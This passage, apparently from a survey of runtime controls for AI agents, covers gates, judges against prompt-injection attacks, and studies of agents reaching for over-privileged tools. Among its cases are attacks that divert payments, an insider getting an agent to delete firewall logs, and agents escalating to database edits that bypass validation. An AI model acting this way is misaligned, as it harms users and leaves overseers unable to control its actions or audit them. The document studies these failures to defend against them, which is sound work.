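Results also depend on what researchers count as a violation. NOMOS reduced violations on airline tasks 26-fold when the customer had to confirm each action separately for it not to count as a violation, but 14-fold when one confirmation could cover a batch. For retail tasks, the reductions were 4.5-fold and 2.6-fold. In a separate banking test, the benchmark recorded no successful attacks on NOMOS, although attacks diverted payments to known payees in 11 of 140 cases, which a user would probably count as failures.

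To find out which of two controls is better for its assistant, a company has to run both on the same tasks with the same model, attacks and scoring.

### Simple checks that raised task success

A gate can help an agent complete more tasks if a forbidden action would make the task fail. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied this with airline tasks from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Its airline tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the airline's written policy forbids it. For example, if the agent cancels an ineligible booking, the tool reports success and leaves the database wrong. Such silent errors caused 78 per cent of the observed failures of an agent using gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

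Reddy and colleagues added four short programs that inspect the database before the agent changes it. The programs block ineligible cancellations, incorrect baggage changes, any change to the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent hasn't read. In 250 runs (50 tasks, five times each), the success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and the share of tasks that the agent completed in all five runs rose from 8 to 26 per cent. A repeat with 750 runs per condition gave almost the same gain in success rate, from 30.8 to 43.1 per cent.

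Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a check refused something. Success on these rose from 13.8 to 33.1 per cent, while the change on the other 24 tasks could be due to chance. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents with the checks handled this correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them did so in at most one, because the checks rely on the database rather than the customer's claims.

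The checks didn't help with retail tasks, where the tools already refuse many forbidden requests. Successes fell from 40 to 37 out of 64, largely because one check contained a bug. The agent also may not recover from a correct refusal. In one airline task, it kept getting the same refusal and failed all five runs.

The checks varied widely in quality. All 161 refusals by the cancellation check were correct, but 40 of the 42 by the baggage check were wrong. By the $3/n$ rule, the cancellation check's true error rate could still be as high as 1.9 per cent, and perhaps higher, since many of its refusals came from repeated runs of the same tasks. Reddy and colleagues credit this check with almost the entire gain. However, removing it from a set of five checks lowered success by only 2 points, and removing any of the others raised success by 3 to 6 points. Chance may explain some of these small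 differences, so it is unclear how much each check contributed.

The results also call for caution because Reddy and colleagues tested the checks on the same tasks they had written them for. Each refusal came with a reason, so some of the gain may come from that advice. With GPT-5.2, a stronger model, success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but they ran this test only once, and the gain could plausibly be as small as 0.4 percentage points.

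### Testing judges with and without an agent

Reddy and colleagues' checks only had to look up facts in a database, whereas Ray tested judges that have to assess meaning. He gave 23 judges the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 97 of them legitimate user requests and 35 attackers' goals. He compared the judges by AUC, the probability that a judge gives a random attack a higher risk score than a random legitimate request. Scoring at random would give an AUC of 0.5.

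The judges scored between 0.660 and 0.858, and larger models weren't consistently better. None was reliably better than the reference judge, Gemma-2-9B, which scored 0.813. With so few items, the test could typically detect only differences of about 0.1 or more, so it may have missed smaller ones.

AUC also doesn't determine how a judge performs at the threshold a gate uses. Ray set the thresholds with conformal risk control. At a target miss rate of 5 per cent, there were too few example attacks for the method, so every judge had to block everything. At a target of 10 per cent, Gemma-2-9B missed 1 per cent of attacks but blocked 78 per cent of legitimate requests. He therefore recommends stating the miss and false-block rates at which a gate will operate.

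The judges saw these instructions without context, such as where each one came from. This may have lowered the scores, because a request to transfer money can be legitimate from the user but an attack from a web page, though Ray doesn't establish whether it did. In a separate test, Ray kept the tool call identical and changed only whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted tool output. In 116 of 123 pairs, a judge with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) rated the call as riskier when the instruction came from tool output. A judge with 3 billion parameters gave both versions the same score in 108 pairs.

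Ray then put these two judges in a gate and had an agent attempt AgentDojo tasks that contained attacks, with 949 runs per condition.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| Larger judge (7 billion) | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
| Smaller judge (3 billion) | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

The smaller judge prevented most of the attacks by blocking most of the calls. The larger judge used a higher threshold, and its effect on attacks could be due to chance. In 560 of the runs, the agent did office work, and no attack succeeded even without a gate. The smaller judge therefore prevented nothing in these runs, and it reduced task completion from 26.4 to 16.3 per cent. A gate tested only on these runs would have appeared to stop every attack.

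Ray repeated the other 389 runs and paired each run that had a gate with the run that had the same task and attack but no gate. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate to agents that changed course after a refusal. Some may instead reflect ordinary variation between runs, since 45 attacks in these runs succeeded against the agent without a gate the first time and 38 the second.

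Good results on the 132 instructions didn't carry over to a running agent. Used in a gate for banking tasks, Gemma-2-9B blocked up to 35 per cent of the agent's calls, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144, and task completion fell from 41 to 33 per cent.

### Agents that choose more power than they need

Some tests examine what an agent does with the authority it has. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. In one, a user asks the agent to change an employee's manager in the company's records. The agent can use any of three ordinary tools, such as a standard personnel form, or three more powerful ones, such as a direct database edit that bypasses validation. Each tool can complete the task alone, but the ordinary ones may return a temporary error.

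The researchers measured how often an agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all the ordinary ones. The rate exceeded 30 per cent for six of the eleven models they tested. It was 64.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B, and below 10 per cent for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors made agents more likely to use a powerful tool. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

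Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent, even though the model became much better at refusing harmful tasks. Training Qwen3-8B specifically to use less privilege reduced its rate to 27.0 per cent.

An easier remedy may be to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, the group that proposed a budget for permissions, tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026). They ran all 544 scenarios on eight models. They added a label such as "administer, cost 9/10" to each tool's description and compared this with an instruction to use the least privilege necessary. To check whether any extra text would have the same effect, they also tried labels that gave only a response time. The table shows results for two of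 the models. "Early" means that the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

| Information added | Qwen3.5-397B, early use | Qwen3.5-397B, finished with ordinary tools only | GPT-5.2, early use | GPT-5.2, finished with ordinary tools only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 50.9% |
| Response times | 42.5% | 19.5% | 6.6% | 49.1% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 21.5% | 2.4% | 52.4% |
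| Instruction | 9.9% | 39.5% | 1.5% | 68.9% |
| Instruction and privilege labels | 2.9% | 51.1% | 0.0% | 65.8% |

Privilege labels halved Qwen3.5-397B's early use of powerful tools, but the share of scenarios it finished with only ordinary tools hardly changed. In most of the affected scenarios, it now tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors and then used a powerful tool. This no longer counts as early use, but it was still unnecessary because every ordinary tool works on the second try. The instruction probably helped more than the labels because it tells the agent to retry at the same level first.

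The results for Llama-3.1-8B show why task completion needs its own measurement. Labels cut its early use from 12.9 to 3.9 per cent, but its task completion also fell from 82.0 to 45.2 per cent, often because it called tools that didn't exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely escalated and completed only 19.9 per cent of tasks without added information. It usually tried each ordinary tool once and then reported the failure. The study counts this as an incomplete task, though a cautious user might prefer it.

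The labels in the main test perfectly separated ordinary tools from powerful ones, which real labels may not do. On two smaller models, most of the benefit remained when 30 per cent of the labels were random. But this also suggests that a model may follow a wrong label, so attackers must not be able to edit the labels.

The two studies obtained quite different rates for some models on the same benchmark. For Llama-3.1-8B, Yang and colleagues found 55.9 per cent and Parkinson and colleagues 12.9. The studies differed in the order of the tools and the software running the models, among other things. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that a model trained to use less privilege did no better than the untrained one with the benchmark's normal prompt (45.0 and 45.2 per cent), but responded more to an added instruction (37.9 per cent,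 against 41.2 for the untrained model).

Even with both the instruction and the labels, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool at least once in 39.3 per cent of scenarios. A developer who needs to rule out such calls still has to block them with a gate or withhold the tools.

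## Connecting standards and law to runtime checks

A company that has tested its gate may still have to show an auditor, regulator or customer that it follows a recognised standard. Standards and laws mostly set goals for organisations, such as accountability or competent oversight, and rarely contain a rule that a program could apply to a $400 payment. Someone therefore has to decide which goals a runtime check can serve and what evidence would show that it serves them.

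### From a goal to a check

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes a method for this. He considers frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and points out that a company can comply with one while its agent has no meaningful controls at run time. His method has five steps:

1. State the goal, such as "only approved vendors may receive purchase orders".
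2. Rewrite it as a precise control.
3. Judge how well a runtime check could enforce it.
4. Assign it to the agent's design, to a runtime check, to later audit, or to a combination. Ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person by default.
5. Name the evidence that the control will produce and the person or department responsible for it.

For the second step, Koch uses a list of seven items:

$$\kappa = \langle a, x, r, \phi, \delta, \epsilon, o \rangle.$$

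In the vendor rule, the principal $a$ is the procurement agent, the action $x$ is creating a purchase order, and the resource $r$ is the vendor's record. The condition $\phi$ is that the vendor is on the approved list, and the decision $\delta$ is to allow or deny. The evidence $\epsilon$ is a signed record of that decision, and the owner $o$ is the procurement department. If nobody can fill in one of these items, the company has found a gap before writing any code.

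The third step applies three main tests to decide whether a goal suits a runtime check. The gate must be able to observe everything it needs before the action. The rule must be determinate, so that applying it takes little social or ethical judgement. The rule must also be time-sensitive, meaning that a later review would come too late, for example because nobody can undo the action. Koch adds that the interruption must be tolerable in practice and the outcome easy to log.

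He gives no formula for combining the tests, and they can conflict. The personal-data rule, for example, is time-sensitive but takes judgement to apply. A rule can also pass the tests even though no gate can enforce it. "Pay every invoice by its due date" is observable, determinate and urgent, but a gate can't make the agent pay, just as it can't make the agent confirm a payment within an hour. A company using the method should also ask whether refusing an action would prevent the violation.

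### A procurement agent

Koch applies the method to an agent that searches vendor catalogues, compares quotes, drafts purchase orders and sends them for approval.

| Requirement | Suits a runtime check? | Where Koch places it |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors receive orders | High | Limited vendor directory, and a check before each order |
| A person approves purchases above €5,000 | High | Approval gate |
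| The agent uses only the systems it needs | High to medium | Narrow credentials, and a check on each tool |
| Supplier ranking is fair, explainable and open to challenge | Low | Design of the ranking, audits, and human review of exceptions |
| Someone can attribute and replay every change | Medium to high | Logging at run time, storage and replay afterwards |

A gate could check a numerical proxy for fairness, such as each vendor's share of orders, but that number might have little to do with what the company meant by fairness. Good design also makes the other checks easier. For example, if the agent has only procurement tools and limited credentials, the vendor check has far fewer routes to cover.

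The €5,000 rule gets a high rating, but as written it applies to each purchase separately, so the agent could split a €9,000 order into two orders of €4,500. Koch recommends testing whether a control accounts for accumulated actions and whether it keeps the meaning of the original goal, and either test should expose this weakness. He hasn't tried the method on a real agent, and he worked from public summaries of the ISO standards instead of their full text. It is therefore unknown whether two reviewers would place the same requirement in the same layer.

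### NIST's project on agent identity

In February 2026, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of NIST, published the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents inside companies, but sets no requirements. The NCCoE asks readers what the project should cover. The proposed topics are telling agents apart from people, authorising them, linking each agent to the user it acts for, logging its actions, and tracking where its data came from. Agents from untrusted outside sources are out of scope for now.

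Some of the questions concern problems that researchers haven't solved either. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, and how to decide whether a user may see an answer that an agent compiled from several sources. They also ask how to keep tamper-proof logs of an agent's actions and intent. Intent is harder to log than actions, because the reason an agent gives may be false even if the record of it is tamper-proof.

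The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to the summary of a talk, Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The planned result is a practice guide with a working example built from commercial products. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments but no guide yet. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the page now uses in place of "AI".)

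NIST's *Back to the Future*, a later post by two of the paper's authors, takes firmer positions. It argues that each agent should have its own identity and credentials, bound to those of its user. If the agent uses the user's account instead, the records can't separate its actions from the user's. This undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something so that they can't later deny it. The post also warns that people may approve requests out of habit, which attackers already exploit by sending someone login prompts until they approve one.

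### What six cyber agencies recommend

Agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance in May 2026, Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Several of their recommendations concern runtime checks:

- A central policy decision point verifies identity and permission for every request.
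- The system's designers or operators decide which actions need a person's approval, and the agent has no say in this.
- In uncertain situations, the agent stops and refers the matter to a person.
- The agent has no write access to logs, and any request to delete logs waits for a person's approval.

The agencies use invented incidents to illustrate the risks. In one, a customer-support agent checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component, and the agent keeps using its stored permissions to call sensitive account functions. In another, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent's permissions allow both, so it deletes the logs.

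For high-stakes actions, the agencies recommend approval from several agents as well as a person. He and Yu's simulation suggests that the extra agents help much less if they tend to make the same mistakes. Stopping by default can also do harm, as in the half-finished database migration. The agencies recommend ways to roll back changes and keep part of a service running, but each company has to work out which response is safe for its system.

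The agencies acknowledge that current evaluation methods are too immature to validate an agent's security reliably. Until these methods improve, they want organisations to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. In a shorter notice from July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended minimal permissions, human approval for high-impact actions, logging and adversarial testing.

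### Logging and oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, unlike this guidance, is binding. Its strictest duties apply to systems that it classes as high-risk. Many of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to the National Law Review, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. AI systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. An assistant that only pays suppliers may fall outside these categories, but an agent that assesses loan applicants probably doesn't.

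The Act distinguishes providers, who supply a system, from deployers, who use it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, includes these duties for high-risk systems:

- Providers must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months unless other laws provide otherwise.
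- Providers must give the authorities access to those logs on a reasoned request.
- If a system doesn't comply with the Act, its provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.
- Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- Deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions.

Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years. If a provider deletes its logs after six months, an investigator who arrives a year later can learn how the gate was supposed to work but not what it did. A company that uses a general-purpose agent to screen job applicants may also have turned it into a high-risk system and taken on the provider's duties, even if it didn't build the agent.

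None of these duties requires a particular policy language, monitor or gate. A system could keep perfect logs even if nothing could have stopped the actions it recorded.

### What a decision log can prove

Suppose the gate writes this entry when it refuses the $400 payment:

```
time: 14:02   agent: assistant   on behalf of: user-12
request: transfer 400 to supplier-17
policy: daily-cap, version 3
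facts: paid_today = 700 (ledger entry 8841)
decision: deny
```

An auditor with the policy file and the ledger can repeat the calculation and confirm that version 3 required a refusal. If the gate signs every entry and includes a fingerprint of the previous one, the auditor can also detect entries that someone altered or removed from the middle of the ledger.

However, the log contains nothing about payments that never reached the gate. To find those, the auditor needs a record that neither the agent nor the gate produces, such as the bank statement. Every payment by the assistant on the statement should match a log entry showing that the gate allowed it, and any payment without a match bypassed the gate. Toyoda and colleagues' tool detects bypasses in software the same way, by comparing a control's records with the kernel's.

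An attack can go unnoticed even when the log is complete. In another incident described by the six agencies, a procurement agent has broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The log looks normal because the trusted agent really did carry out these actions. To detect the attack, an auditor would also have to know what the user had asked for.

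Records of human approval have a similar weakness. An entry can prove that someone using a reviewer's account approved a payment, but not that the reviewer understood it. To show competent oversight, a company would also need records of training and workload. If the log shows one person approving 300 payments in ten minutes, that is evidence against effective oversight.

### Building an assurance case

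An assurance case is a structured argument from evidence to a claim. In *Runtime Certification*, Rushby (2008) contrasts it with the traditional approach in aviation, where developers produce the evidence that a standard specifies but leave the argument mostly implicit. For example, one aviation standard requires a demanding kind of code test, but it isn't clear whether the results are meant to show thorough testing, good requirements or the absence of unintended functions.

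For the payments assistant, the claim might be that it never pays a supplier more than $1,000 in a day and always sends refunds on time. Each of the components from earlier sections supports part of this claim:

| Evidence | What it contributes | What the argument still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy file | The exact rule, which a solver can compare with other versions | Proof that the gate uses this file, and that the rule is the intended one |
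| Access log | The gate's decision on each request it received | Proof that no payment bypasses the gate |
| Monitor verdict | The recorded payments have obeyed the rule so far | Accurate records, and a reason to expect the same of later runs |
| Tested fallback | The refund goes out from the states in the tests | Proof that the fallback starts in time, and an argument for untested states |

Rushby suggests writing the argument as a theorem where possible:

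$$A_1, \dots, A_n, S \vdash R.$$

If the assumptions $A_1$ to $A_n$ hold, the design $S$ provably meets the requirement $R$. The assumptions for the cap include that only the gate has the bank credentials, the ledger contains every payment and the clock is right. An auditor can challenge each assumption separately.

### Moving part of certification to run time

Certification is a judgement that using a system in a given setting won't pose unacceptable risks, traditionally made on the finished system before use. Rushby proposes doing part of it while the system is running, because some systems adapt to circumstances that nobody anticipated. Monitors would check the assumptions and safety claims in the assurance case. For the payment cap, a program could compare the ledger with the bank's records every hour. If they didn't match, the argument for the cap would no longer hold, even without proof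 that the assistant had overpaid anyone, so the gate might pause further payments until someone found the cause.

Rushby uses aircraft incidents to show what monitors should check. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel while other tanks held plenty. A computer was sending correct commands to the fuel pumps, but a fault kept the commands from reaching them. Checking the computers against their detailed requirements wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the requirements were wrong. Monitoring a property closer to the aircraft's safety, such as "the pumps run at least once an hour", might have caught it. Similarly, the company should check what suppliers and customers received, as well as whether the gate applied its rules correctly.

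Some assumptions are impossible to monitor directly. In another 2005 incident, a Boeing 777's navigation unit restarted on the assumption that at most one of its accelerometers was faulty. Two were faulty, and the autopilot responded to essentially random data. Rushby notes that a system often can't identify which of its components are faulty. Similarly, a gate often can't detect from an invoice alone whether an attacker has altered it.

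The response to an alarm can do more harm than the original fault. In 1997, software on an American Airlines flight classified the aircraft's rapid roll as implausible and reset the displays. The roll was real, and the pilots lost their instruments while trying to recover from it. An automatic response to a failed assumption therefore needs its own safety argument.

Rushby doesn't want runtime checks to replace assurance before use. He assumes that conventional methods already make accidents rare in the conditions that designers anticipated, which nobody has shown for language-model agents. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose a certificate that ties one version of an agent to the permissions, rules and level of autonomy it was tested under. In their pilot, their test scenarios covered only 48.3 per cent of the regulatory requirements,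 compared with 33.1 per cent for a common method based on user personas. Unlike a safety argument that rests only on the gate, the certificate wouldn't cover the next version of the agent.
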